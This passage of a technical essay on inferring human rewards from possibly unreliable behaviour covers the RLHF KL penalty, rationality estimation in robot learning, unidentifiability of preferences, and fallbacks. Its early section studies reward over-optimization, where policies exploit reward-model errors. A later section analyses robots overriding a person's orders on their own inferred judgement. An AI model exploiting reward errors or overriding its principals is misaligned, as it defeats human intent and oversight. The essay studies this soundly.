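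$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the theorem that the best policy is the reference distribution tilted towards answers with high reward:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,r(y)/\lambda}$$

This has the same form as a power posterior, which multiplies the prior by the exponential of η times the log-likelihood. Here 1/λ takes the place of η. When λ is very large, the policy stays close to the reference model, and as λ shrinks towards zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers.

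A power posterior, however, stays close to a distribution over *rewards*, from which the learner can still work out the best action in each new situation. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to a distribution over *answers*, and a language model held at that distribution keeps answering as it did before. The reward model is also fitted to the human comparisons at full weight. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that the penalty limits the damage a wrong reward can do, but "it does not repair the proxy itself".

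The penalty's protection depends on how rare the wrongly rewarded answers are. Suppose the reference model gives a flawed answer one time in 1,000, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 units above all the others, which get equal scores.

| λ | Chance of the flawed answer after training |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 1 | 96% |

The flawed answer dominates once the error divided by λ exceeds ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Reward models tend to make their worst errors on answers unlike those they were trained on. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) explains the penalty as a way to keep the language model in the region where the reward model is well trained. Since the training comparisons come from the reference model's own answers, the answers that the penalty discourages most are also those that the reward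 model's training data covers least.

Experiments in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) support this explanation. A language model trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. The researchers then fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic, so that it no longer overestimated unfamiliar answers. With this reward model, training without the penalty gave better results, presumably because the penalty was now preventing real improvements.

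Some recent large training runs have dropped the penalty. The 2026 paper on regret optimisation cites one that improved reasoning with rule-based rewards, and another whose developers argued that a model may move far from its starting point if this helps it reason. The first doesn't undermine the case for the penalty in preference training, because checking an answer against a rule doesn't require a model of how people judge. The penalty can be weaker when errors in the reward are less of a concern.

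When most of the comparisons favour the biased answer, as they did with Horter and colleagues' simulated judges, no finite penalty helps. A reward model that scores the biased answer above the correct one raises the odds of the biased answer at every finite λ, even if the reference model rarely gave it. The best penalty is then infinite, which leaves the language model unchanged.

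## Letting the learner infer how far to trust the person

A designer who fixes the weight on behaviour has to guess how reliable people are before the learner has observed any of them. A Bayesian designer can instead give the learner several models of human behaviour, assign each a probability, and have the learner update those probabilities from the behaviour it observes. These models can include one in which behaviour is unrelated to the reward.

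### A list of human models

As before, 80% of drivers care only about time, and the learner sees one trip along the back road. It now thinks that the driver is either 90% or 60% reliable, and gives the 90% model a probability of w. For a single trip, only the average reliability matters:

$$0.9\,w + 0.6\,(1 - w) = 0.6 + 0.3\,w$$

With this prior, the learner switches to the back road only if the reliability is above 0.8, so w has to be above two thirds. The doubtful designer used the same threshold to decide whether to withhold a trip, but a learner with both models can apply it itself.

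The trip also lowers w, the probability that the driver is 90% reliable. Averaged over the prior, a 90% reliable driver takes the back road on 26% of trips and a 60% reliable driver on 44%, so a back-road trip is evidence that the driver is the less reliable one. If w was two thirds before the trip, it is 0.54 afterwards. The learner attributes a surprising choice partly to an unusual preference and partly to a mistake.

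With more trips, the learner can judge reliability from how consistent the driver is. This table starts from w = 0.5:

| Trips observed | Probability that she is 90% reliable | Probability that she values quiet | The same, if the learner assumes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 back road | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 6 back road, 4 motorway | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| 9 back road, 1 motorway | 0.89 | 0.99 | Above 0.9999 |

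In the middle row, the learner has almost ruled out the 90% model, and its belief is close to the 0.36 that a learner with the correct 60% figure would hold.

For any list of human models m, the learner's posterior is an average of the posteriors it would have under each model:

$$Q(\theta \mid b) = \sum_m Q(m \mid b)\, Q(\theta \mid b, m)$$

If one of the models treats behaviour as unrelated to reward, its posterior over rewards is the same as the prior. The more probability the learner assigns to this model, the more it relies on the prior.

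### If the true model is on the list

Good's theorem didn't apply to the overconfident learner because the learner chose using one probability distribution while another generated the trips. If a share w of drivers are 90% reliable and the rest are 60% reliable, a learner with both models and the right w has the correct distribution. The theorem then applies, so looking at the trip can't hurt the learner on average.

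The probabilities the learner gives to the models matter, as well as which models are on its list. Suppose it gives the 90% model a probability of 0.9, but every driver it meets is 60% reliable. It expects an average reliability of 87%, so it follows a single trip over its prior and is right 60% of the time, when the prior would have been right 80% of the time. The true model was on the list, but one trip did not provide enough evidence for the learner to favour it.

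If the learner's prior over rewards is accurate and the true human model has a prior probability of w, inferring how far to trust the person raises the learner's average log loss by at most ln(1/w) compared with knowing the true model. This is because the learner gives each combination of reward and behaviour at least w times its true probability. For w = 0.1 the limit is 2.3 nats, however many trips the learner sees, but there is no such limit for a learner with a single wrong model.

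### If it is not

Gelman and Shalizi doubt that the true model is ever among those being considered. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2011), they write that however many specifications they think of, "there are always others which had not occurred to us". They compare a Bayesian program to an agent working for a scientist. The agent is certain one of its hypotheses is exactly true, while the scientist is fairly sure none of them is.

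Adding an entry for "none of the above" doesn't solve the problem, because the learner needs the probability of the behaviour under each entry, and nobody can calculate that for an explanation nobody has thought of. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if someone could, the entry would change the posterior substantially rather than slightly.

The driver example shows how much the learner's conclusion depends on the number chosen. Suppose the learner gives half its probability to a 90% reliable driver and half to "none of the above", and then sees five back-road trips in a row. If it treats "none of the above" as a coin toss, five such trips have a probability of 1/32, and it ends up 83% sure that she values quiet. If it treats "none of the above" as something like a closed slip road that forces her onto the back road, the five trips were certain to happen, and it ends up only 28% sure. The learner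 therefore recommends the back road in the first case and the motorway in the second, even though "none of the above" makes her behaviour unrelated to reward in both.

When two models might both be partly right, Gelman and Shalizi would rather build one larger model that contains both than split their belief 40% to 60%. Letting the rationality parameter β vary in the Boltzmann model can provide such a larger model. It covers every degree of reliability, including β = 0, where behaviour is unrelated to reward. But it does not cover the closed slip road, because a driver with β = 0 picks every available route equally often.

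### Reading β as confidence in the model

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed estimating β while the robot is running. The robot was a small drone flying through a room where someone was walking. Its model predicted that she would walk straight to a known goal, but she might walk around a coffee spill that was missing from the model. Walking around a spill is rational, so Fisac and colleagues treat a low β as a sign that the model is failing rather than evidence that the person is irrational.

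The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities after every step she takes. When she swerves, low values become more likely, its predictions of where she will go become more spread out, and it keeps further away. Between steps it evens out the probabilities slightly, so that old observations gradually count for less. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) infers the person's goal along with β and lets both change over time.

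The drone was predicting movement. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, applied the idea to a robot arm that learns what people want from their pushes, and in 2020 Bobu and colleagues extended it to full demonstrations. They call the inferred β *situational confidence*. The person's reward is minus a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's distance from the table, and θ is the list of weights. The human model P(x | θ, β) is the Boltzmann formula applied to a whole demonstrated path x, and the learner updates its beliefs about θ and β together:

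$$Q(\theta, \beta \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid \theta, \beta)\,Q(\theta, \beta)}{\sum_{\theta', \beta'} P(x \mid \theta', \beta')\,Q(\theta', \beta')}$$

If some θ makes the path look nearly optimal, that θ and a high β become more probable together. If the path looks poor under every θ, a high β would make the path very improbable, so low values of β become more probable. At β = 0, the learner's beliefs about θ return to the prior.

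Suppose the drivers can also take a coast road, which takes 25 minutes, like the back road, and is three-quarters as quiet. One driver takes it for the sea views, which the learner's rewards leave out. If she valued quiet, the back road would have been 0.5 units better than the coast road, and if she cared only about time, the motorway would have been 1 unit better. One learner assumes β = 10, and another gives β = 0 and β = 10 equal probability. Both start with a probability of 0.20 that she values quiet.

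| Trip | Values quiet, β fixed at 10 | Values quiet, β inferred | Probability of β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back road | 0.9998 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Coast road | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.996 |

The learner with a fixed β has to choose between two bad explanations and becomes almost certain of the less bad one. The learner that infers β concludes that it can't learn anything from the trip and keeps its prior. This caution is a disadvantage when she takes the back road, because after one trip the learner can't yet rule out that she chose at random.

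### Making the inference computable

Doubling every weight in θ and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the value of β is meaningful only if the size of θ is fixed. Bobu and colleagues require θ to have length 1, so that θ gives only the relative importance of the features and a high β means the same thing for every θ.

The learner considered three features: how efficiently the arm moves, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. Each weight could be 0, 0.5 or 1 before rescaling, which left 19 distinct values of θ. β could take nine values from 0.01 to 100, each roughly three times the last. The learner started with equal probability on each of the 171 combinations. Because the grid did not include β = 0, the learner returned only approximately to its prior at the lowest β.

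The denominator of the Boltzmann formula is a sum over every path the person could have shown, which is too large to compute. Bobu and colleagues replaced it with a sum over 1,500 paths, each the best one found for a random θ. They admit they can't justify this sampling theoretically, though it worked well in practice.

### What twelve demonstrators revealed

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. Having told the participants which feature to prioritise, the researchers knew whether it was among the three the learner could represent.

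When people were told to keep the cup away from the laptop, the learner inferred the right θ and a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. Two people came too close to the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations raised the probability of the right θ but lowered the most probable β from about 100 to about 1.

When people were told to keep the cup away from their bodies, a distance that none of the three features measures, the learner's probabilities stayed almost even across the 19 values of θ and concentrated on the lowest β. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the estimate of β further. A learner with a fixed, high β would have had to explain the demonstrations by one of its three features.

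Keeping the cup close to the table was harder to teach. The best path under the learner's formula drops straight to the table and then slides along just above it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration left several values of θ plausible, but all 12 together identified the right one. So a low β can also mean that the designer defined a familiar goal in a way that doesn't match how people pursue it.

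### A faster method for pushes

People can also correct the arm while it is moving, and then the learner has to respond almost at once. The joint update is too slow for this, so Bobu and colleagues split it into two steps.

The learner first works out how a push changes the planned path and its features. It then calculates the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount. If u is the actual push, u* the smallest sufficient one, k the number of dimensions of the push and λ the assumed cost of effort, the estimate is

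$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

The bracket measures wasted effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table will push it straight down, which wastes little effort and gives a high β. A mostly sideways push may also lower the cup a little, but it wastes much of the effort if lowering the cup was the goal, so β is small and the person probably wanted something else.

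The second step turns β̂ into p, the probability that one of the learner's features explains the push. To calibrate this, the researchers asked 12 more people to correct a particular feature once each, while the arm followed a set path and learned nothing. They then calculated β̂ with and without that feature among the learner's features. The estimates were significantly higher when the feature was included (p-value 0.0017). When it was missing, the pushes still changed the learner's other features, so a learner that trusted every push would have learned things people did not mean to teach.

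With Φ_R for the features of the planned path and Φ_D for those of the path after the push, the update is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta - \alpha\,p\,(\Phi_D - \Phi_R)$$

Here α is the step size. At p = 1 the learner trusts every push, as in the standard update, and at p = 0 it keeps its previous estimate. Because people often accidentally disturb several features at once, the researchers estimated β separately for each feature.

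### Ask, discard or average

What a learner should do with a low β depends on the job. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person should stop and ask when, for every θ, the most probable β is below a threshold ε:

$$\arg\max_\beta\, Q(\beta \mid \theta, x) < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

A robot with its own task could use the same test to decide when to discard the input and continue the task. The recommended way to set ε is with a few simulated demonstrations, because the absolute size of β has no meaning on its own.

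The third option needs no threshold. The learner averages over β and chooses the action with the best expected reward under its beliefs about θ. If all the probability is at β = 0, the learner acts on the prior alone. If one θ explains the input perfectly and the others don't, it acts on that θ. In between, it gives the behaviour partial weight. This looks like the best default, because a threshold discards weak evidence that might still improve the decision. Asking the person is worth the interruption when a mistake would be serious and they can supply the missing information.

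Later systems try to ask better questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* compares demonstrations. Features that people control carefully vary less between demonstrations than features they neglect. The robot then explains in words which features it is unsure about and requests demonstrations of them. This recovered the reward better than random requests did, both in simulation and in a study with a real robot arm. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a similar analysis to choose pairs of paths for the person to compare, which takes less effort than giving another demonstration.

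The best kind of question also depends on β. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback when people were reliable, but comparisons were more informative when they were not. A comparison has only two options, and the learner can pick a useful pair, whereas an unreliable demonstrator often produces behaviour that would fit any reward. Ghosal and colleagues also collected comparisons from seven people, along with demonstrations that the same people gave using deliberately slippery controls. Fitting a separate β to each kind of feedback gave better results from demonstrations than assuming β = 1, and helped most when the learner could choose what to ask for.

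### The robot-arm study

Bobu and colleagues tested the method for pushes with 12 people aged 18 to 30, six women and six men. Ten had a technical background and none had used the robot before. Each person used two learners in random order, without knowing how either worked. One trusted every push and the other estimated β.

In two of the four tasks, the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each pair, the learner had the feature that the participant needed to correct. In the other task it lacked that feature, and the researchers also asked participants to correct any unwanted side effects. Before each task, participants saw the faulty path and then the path they should teach, so everyone had the same goal. They practised once and then did two recorded rounds.

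Regret was the difference in features between the path the arm followed and the best path for the true reward.

| Measure | Learner lacks the feature | Learner has the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

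Participants also reported less unintended learning by the learner that estimated β (p = 0.0046). They rated the two learners about equally on completing the task and on understanding what they wanted.

Estimating β made the learner more cautious when it lacked the feature and did not clearly make it perform worse when it had the feature. However, a p-value near 1 does not prove that the two learners perform equally well, and a study of 12 people could easily miss a small difference. The study also did not test a robot that ignored every push. Such a robot would have avoided unintended learning where the learner lacked the feature, so the result shows that estimating β is better than trusting everyone, but not that it is better than always using the prior. The other two tasks are the evidence for preferring β estimation to the prior, because a robot that ignored every push could not have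 learned the correction in them.

### When a high β is misplaced

According to Bobu and colleagues, the greatest weakness of this approach is that a learner can explain behaviour well with the wrong reward. The more rewards it considers, the more likely one of them is to fit any given demonstration. A single wrong reward is unlikely to fit all the behaviour only if that behaviour is plentiful and varied, and *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu et al., 2020) leaves open how much is enough.

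This happened even with three features. When the researchers changed the starting position and again asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, some of the paths also happened to avoid the laptop. From one of these paths, the learner inferred with a high β that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants took a shorter path without avoiding the laptop, which gave a low β. With all 12 combined, the learner still leaned towards inferring that people cared about the laptop, but with less confidence.

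A low β has the opposite problem, because the learner can't tell from it whether its set of rewards or its model of how people choose is wrong. This hardly matters for the next action, since either is a reason to disregard the behaviour. But it matters for fixing the learner, because a wrong set of rewards needs a new feature, while a wrong model of choice needs a better account of people's mistakes. It also affects how far to trust the prior, because if the set of rewards is missing a feature, the prior is missing it too.

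A consistent bias can be worse than either. The short-sighted driver cares only about time but avoids the slip-road queue every morning. After ten back-road trips, the learner that chose between β = 0 and β = 10 assigns a probability of less than 0.0001 to random choice and more than 99.9% to her valuing quiet. Inferring β does not prevent this error, because β measures how consistently she acts as if she wanted something, and she takes the back road every time.

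A good fit can also be uninformative about the reward. Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted people who gave each step a tenth of the weight of the one before. A Boltzmann model fitted their behaviour almost perfectly, yet a learner using it did worse than one whose model included the bias, because nearly every reward fitted equally well. A full posterior would at least reveal this problem, because it would stay close to the prior.

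Watching many people helps only if they make different mistakes. Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, infer rewards and each worker's reliability together from comparisons. Workers who answer at random agree with the others only by chance, so the learner can detect them by their low agreement. But two judges who each independently pick the biased answer three times in four agree 62.5% of the time, as often as two judges who are each right three times in four. To tell these groups apart, the learner needs information besides their answers. Horter and colleagues relied on their bias-detecting language model for this, and note that earlier methods set β for a whole scenario rather than for each judgement.

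The designer can also add the suspected bias to the list. Suppose the learner gives a probability of v to the idea that the driver is short-sighted and takes the back road nine times in ten whatever she wants, and otherwise assumes that she is 90% reliable. However many back-road trips it sees, its probability that she values quiet never exceeds

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\,v}$$

If v is above one quarter, this is below one half, and the learner recommends the motorway for as long as it watches her. It does the same for drivers who really value quiet, because their trips look identical to hers.

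## Testing the human model and choosing what to fall back on

The designer can't tell a short-sighted driver from one who values quiet by watching more trips, but she can still test the human model before relying on it. Most tests check only whether the model fits or predicts behaviour. To test whether it recovers rewards, she needs people whose rewards she already knows.

### Behaviour that the model rules out

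If someone does something the human model gives zero probability, such as picking an option outside the learner's assumed set, the model is certainly wrong, and Freedman and colleagues would have the robot revert to its safe baseline. A model of perfect choice also rules out options within the set that are never the best. For example, the coast road takes as long as the back road and is less quiet, so it is never the best of the three roads, whether the driver likes or dislikes quiet. A single trip on the coast road therefore disproves the model.

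A Boltzmann model gives every available option some probability, so observed choices can make the model implausible but can't strictly rule it out. With β = 10 and a prior of 0.2 that a driver values quiet, the learner expects about one trip in 730 to follow the coast road. If one trip in ten does, the designer can reject the model, but as with a low inferred β, she still won't know what is wrong with it.

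Passing this test is weak evidence that the human model is correct, because people with strong biases may still make choices that are plausible under it. For example, many rewards would explain the purchase made by the shopper who overlooked the cheap peanuts.

### Predicting behaviour the learner has not seen

A stricter test is to fit the model to some of the behaviour and check its predictions on the rest. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, did this with 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The standard model assumed that people plan over the whole task. The alternative assumed that they look only a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number varies with the situation. On road layouts and traffic scenarios held out of training, the alternative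 predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions, against 54.9% for the standard model. For the drivers, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%.

Even so, the better model inferred a reward consistent with the standard model's, so a designer who wanted only the reward may have gained little. The experimenters set the scoring rules for both tasks, and comparing inferred rewards with those rules would be a more direct test.

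Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, found a much larger gap between prediction and reward. They inferred rewards from simulated people in gridworlds, then measured how much true reward a robot earned by optimising the inferred reward and how well each method predicted the same people's moves after the walls had changed. For a person who always chose perfectly, the best predictor was right 72.4% of the time, but a robot optimising its inferred reward earned only 2.6% of the maximum true reward. The worst predictor was right 25.7% of the time, and its inferred reward led the robot to earn 98.1%. Many squares had several equally good moves, which lowers accuracy and may partly explain the worst predictor's score, but doesn't explain why the best predictor's inferred reward led to so little true reward.

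The best predictor had learned the reward and the person's way of choosing together, with no starting assumption about either. It could assign a low reward to the person's goal, as long as it also modelled the person as preferring low rewards. Its predictions would still be right, but a robot that maximised the inferred reward would avoid the goal.

Predicting what people will do is enough for some purposes, such as imitating them, which Skalse and Abate point out does not require knowing their true preferences. A learner needs to know those preferences if it will act for people in new situations.

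### Many rewards behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes every bias. The learner sees only the behaviour, p(R). Any behaviour is consistent with any reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

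Suppose a driver takes the back road every day. Three extreme explanations fit perfectly:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because every outcome is worth zero to her | Takes the back road whatever she wants |
| To take the back road, for its own sake | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid the back road | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

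More data can't separate these explanations, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. This problem is worse than the usual ambiguity about rewards, much of which a learner can remove by watching a rational person in enough different environments.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the three in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward. Given any explanation that fits, a short program can recover the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, and another can turn that behaviour into any of the three. Each of the three therefore needs a program at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest explanation that fits.

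The same argument applies to an explanation and its opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise instead of maximise adds very little to the program's length, so the learner has no good reason based on simplicity to believe that the driver likes the back road rather than hates it.

"Slightly longer" leaves some room for objection. The result depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true explanation could be the shortest. Even in a reasonable language, a prior that halves with each extra bit would favour an explanation ten bits shorter than another by about 1,000 to 1. But nothing ensures that the shorter explanation is the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that the true one is much longer because it has to record the strength of every bias. For instance, it would have to include why an irrelevant number affects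 what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts rewards with theories in physics. A physicist can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions, but two rewards that predict the same behaviour can require opposite actions from anyone who tries to help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his confident play that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

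People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and a learner needs some too.

### Tasks whose reward is already known

A task with a known reward supplies such an assumption. If a designer asks a driver to get to work as fast as possible and she takes the slower back road, the designer can count the trip as a mistake. Because the reward is known, her behaviour is evidence about the planner. Partial knowledge of the reward is sometimes enough. Schwarzer and colleagues cite earlier work that estimated people's driving skill by assuming that hitting obstacles is bad.

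Such tasks are useful only if people choose the same way in them as they do when pursuing their own goals. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption.

The researchers tested how much known rewards help. They simulated a person who chose perfectly and five people with biases: two forms of hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, and overconfidence and underconfidence about where a move would lead. They also simulated a noisy version of each of the six. For each kind of person, they trained a neural network on 7,000 examples with known rewards to plan as that person did. They then held the network fixed and, for 1,000 further examples, adjusted the reward until the network reproduced the person's behaviour.

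The table gives the average percentage of the maximum reward that a robot earned by optimising the inferred reward:

| Human model | People without noise | Noisy people | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect choice | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network trained on known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network that starts from perfect choice, then adapts | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
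| Exact planner that assumes nearly perfect choice | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Training on known rewards gave the best overall average, but the gains were modest. It did no better than assuming perfect choice for people without noise, and about eight points better than assuming Boltzmann choice for noisy people. The network also planned less accurately than an exact calculation. For people without noise, the exact planner beat the trained network by nine points, although it had the wrong model for five of the six. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. That is true for people without noise, but the exact planner did very badly when people were noisy.

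The fourth method had no known rewards but came within about three points of the one that did. It began by assuming that people choose perfectly, then adjusted the planner and the reward together. Without that starting point, it was the same as the method that predicted best and earned 2.6%. The assumption that people are roughly rational therefore mostly took the place of known rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann say such an assumption cannot come from behaviour alone.

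Schwarzer and colleagues later obtained nearly the highest possible score on the same benchmark with a network trained to go directly from behaviour to reward, without a planner. This suggests that the weak point in the 2019 experiment was the planning network, not the use of known rewards. Their method also helps a designer who is worried about doing worse than the prior. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average reward for each kind of behaviour. If some behaviour carries no information, the best prediction is the average over all the training tasks, so the network falls back to the prior without a separate rule, provided it has enough data and each reward is as common in training as in use.

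None of these experiments included a learner that kept its prior.

### Obeying the person

A learner with an unreliable human model could also just do what the person says. Milli and colleagues compare this with acting on inferred rewards. In each round, a person who knows θ orders an action o, and the robot takes an action a, which may be different. The *autonomy advantage* is the average reward the robot gains by using its own judgement:

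$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(a) - r_\theta(o)\big]$$

If the prior and the human model are correct, a robot that acts on its posterior mean never has a negative advantage, because it could always have chosen to obey. If the person makes mistakes, the advantage is positive.

If a passenger gives a driverless taxi an order every day, and 90% of her orders are for the road that suits her, an obedient taxi takes the right road 90% of the time. If she always wants the faster road, a taxi that infers this can ignore her mistakes and be right every time. With one unit of reward for each right choice, it averages 0.1 more reward per order than the obedient taxi.

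Now suppose that on 30% of days she has a carsick child with her and needs the back road, but the taxi has no record of passengers' children. It concludes that she wants the motorway and treats every order for the back road as a slip. It is right only 70% of the time, so its advantage is −0.2.

Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with ten actions, ten features and a β of 0.5. (They write this as 2 because their rationality parameter is larger when choices are more random.) Their robot acted on the single best-fitting reward. When it lacked some of the features the person cared about, it could do worse than an obedient robot. When it had extra, irrelevant features, it still did better than the obedient robot, so they recommend including too many features rather than too few.

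A wrong β did not change this robot's behaviour, because it only rescales the best-fitting reward. It can, however, change the behaviour of a robot that acts on the posterior mean.

Milli and colleagues also devised a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it finds the reward that best fits that order alone and checks whether this reward would have led it to take the ordered action. An order fails when no reward in the robot's set makes the ordered action the best one, as with the coast road. If too many of the ten fail, the robot keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate. In simulations, the robot earned more reward with this test than without it when features were missing, and did just as well when none were.

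The test can miss serious errors. Each of the taxi's two roads is best under some reward, so all the passenger's orders pass. In a setting like the simulations, a robot that knows only nine of the ten features can find a reward that makes any given one of the ten actions best, so it would never notice that a feature was missing.

Predicting each order from the other orders is a stronger check. The taxi expects its passenger to slip 10% of the time, but she orders the back road on 34% of days. Over 50 days that means about 17 such orders instead of 5, and the chance of at least 17 under the taxi's model is less than one in 200,000. The taxi still can't tell from this whether it lacks a feature or has a careless passenger, and if she is careless, obeying her may be the wrong response.

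### Which fallback to use

If a learner sets its inferences aside, it still has to do something.

| Fallback | When it is best |
|---|---|
| Best action under the prior | The prior is accurate, and the person's orders or answers are less reliable than the prior |
| Cautious action | The designer doubts the prior too, but knows which outcomes are dangerous |
| Obedience | The person is present, and her orders are right more often than the prior's recommendation |
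| Asking a question | A mistake costs more than the interruption, and the person can answer reliably |

Obedience and the prior are easy to compare when all mistakes are equally bad. If the prior's recommendation is right 80% of the time, obeying is better only if more than 80% of orders are right. By this test, it is better to obey the taxi passenger, but not a passenger who is right only 60% of the time.

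If the prior is accurate, the action with the highest expected reward under it already accounts for danger. Suppose a robot arm gains 1 by carrying a cup along the right path, loses 3 by taking the wrong one, and gets 0 for putting the cup down. If the prior is right about the path 80% of the time, continuing is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average. If it is right only 70% of the time, continuing loses 0.2 on average. A designer should therefore impose the cautious action if she thinks the prior's true accuracy is below 75%, even if continuing has the higher expected reward under the prior.

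Being cautious also requires some knowledge of what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and others, which shows that if every reward is possible, any policy will have at least half the largest possible regret under some reward. Regret here is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that reward. The bound holds because a policy with less than half the largest regret under one reward has more than half under the opposite reward. Putting the cup down is cautious only because the designer already knows that people dislike spills more than delays.

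How much a question is worth depends on how reliable the answer is. With the 80% prior and one unit for each right choice, a perfectly reliable answer is worth 0.2, so the learner should ask if interrupting the person reduces the reward by less than that. An answer that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.1. One that is right 75% of the time is worth nothing by itself, because the learner should follow the prior whatever the person says.

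### Choosing what to ask

A robot learning from demonstrations may need to ask the person questions, because her behaviour doesn't show why she neglected something. Suppose she carries a cup at very different distances from a laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* points out that she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy keeping the cup upright. To decide how much variation is suspicious, the robot simulates people who care about each feature and people who don't, then compares their demonstrations with hers.

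In its user study, 12 people gave extra demonstrations after different kinds of request. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The learned reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked without an explanation, and by 0.016 when people saw what the robot currently did. The changes are small, and the experimenters made sure that the robot always named the right feature, but asking for more demonstrations without saying why can still make the learned reward worse.

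In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot in effect falls back one feature at a time. It keeps what it learned about features that people controlled carefully. For features they neglected, it discards the demonstrations and treats all weights as equally likely. For features that a language model labels irrelevant, it concentrates its beliefs on weights near zero. Its questions then usually compare paths that differ in a neglected feature, because it expects those answers to be the most informative.

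In simulation, this method earned 13.0% more than the standard approach after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The standard approach starts from everything the demonstrations seemed to show, so it uses its first questions to correct what it wrongly learned. But the robot can also discard too much. When it mistook a carefully controlled feature for a neglected one, it started from a worse position and needed answers to replace the information it had thrown away.

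A study with 12 people, in which the robot knew which features had been neglected, found that the adjusted beliefs and an explanation of what to look at each improved the learned reward, and that using both helped most. The simulations suggest that the robot shouldn't direct attention to one feature for too long. If people judge only the distance to the laptop, their answers don't show how to weigh that distance against keeping the cup upright, and the learned reward eventually gets worse.

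### A procedure for deciding

A designer can combine these tests into five steps. The example is a navigation system that may update on a driver's trips using a human model that assumes trips are 90% reliable.

**1. The designer scores the prior** by finding out how often its best action is right for people like those the learner will serve. If careful interviews with 100 drivers show that 80 care only about time, recommending the motorway to everyone is right about 80% of the time. Tasks with assigned goals can't provide this figure, because the experimenter decides how common each goal is.

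**Step 2** is to list plausible human models, including noisier versions of the one the learner uses and models that would reverse its conclusions. In this example, the drivers might be 90% reliable, 60% reliable, or so short-sighted that they take the back road nine times in ten regardless of what they want.

**3. The designer simulates the learner against each model** by generating trips from that model, running the learner's usual update and comparing the learner's recommendations with the prior's 80%.

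| Simulated drivers | Right after 1 trip | Right after 17 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 90% reliable | 90% | Above 99.9% |
| 60% reliable | 60% | 80.1% |
| Short-sighted | 26% | 20% |

If the learner did better than the prior under every plausible model, the designer could use the behaviour without further tests. But after one trip it does worse than the prior under two of the three models, so she needs to find out which model is closest to the truth.

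**4. Calibration on known rewards.** The designer gives drivers 20 tasks, asking for the fastest route in ten and the quietest in the other ten. The tasks should include the conditions that would reveal a suspected bias. If she tests only on Sundays, when there is no queue at the slip road, short-sighted drivers may look perfectly reliable.

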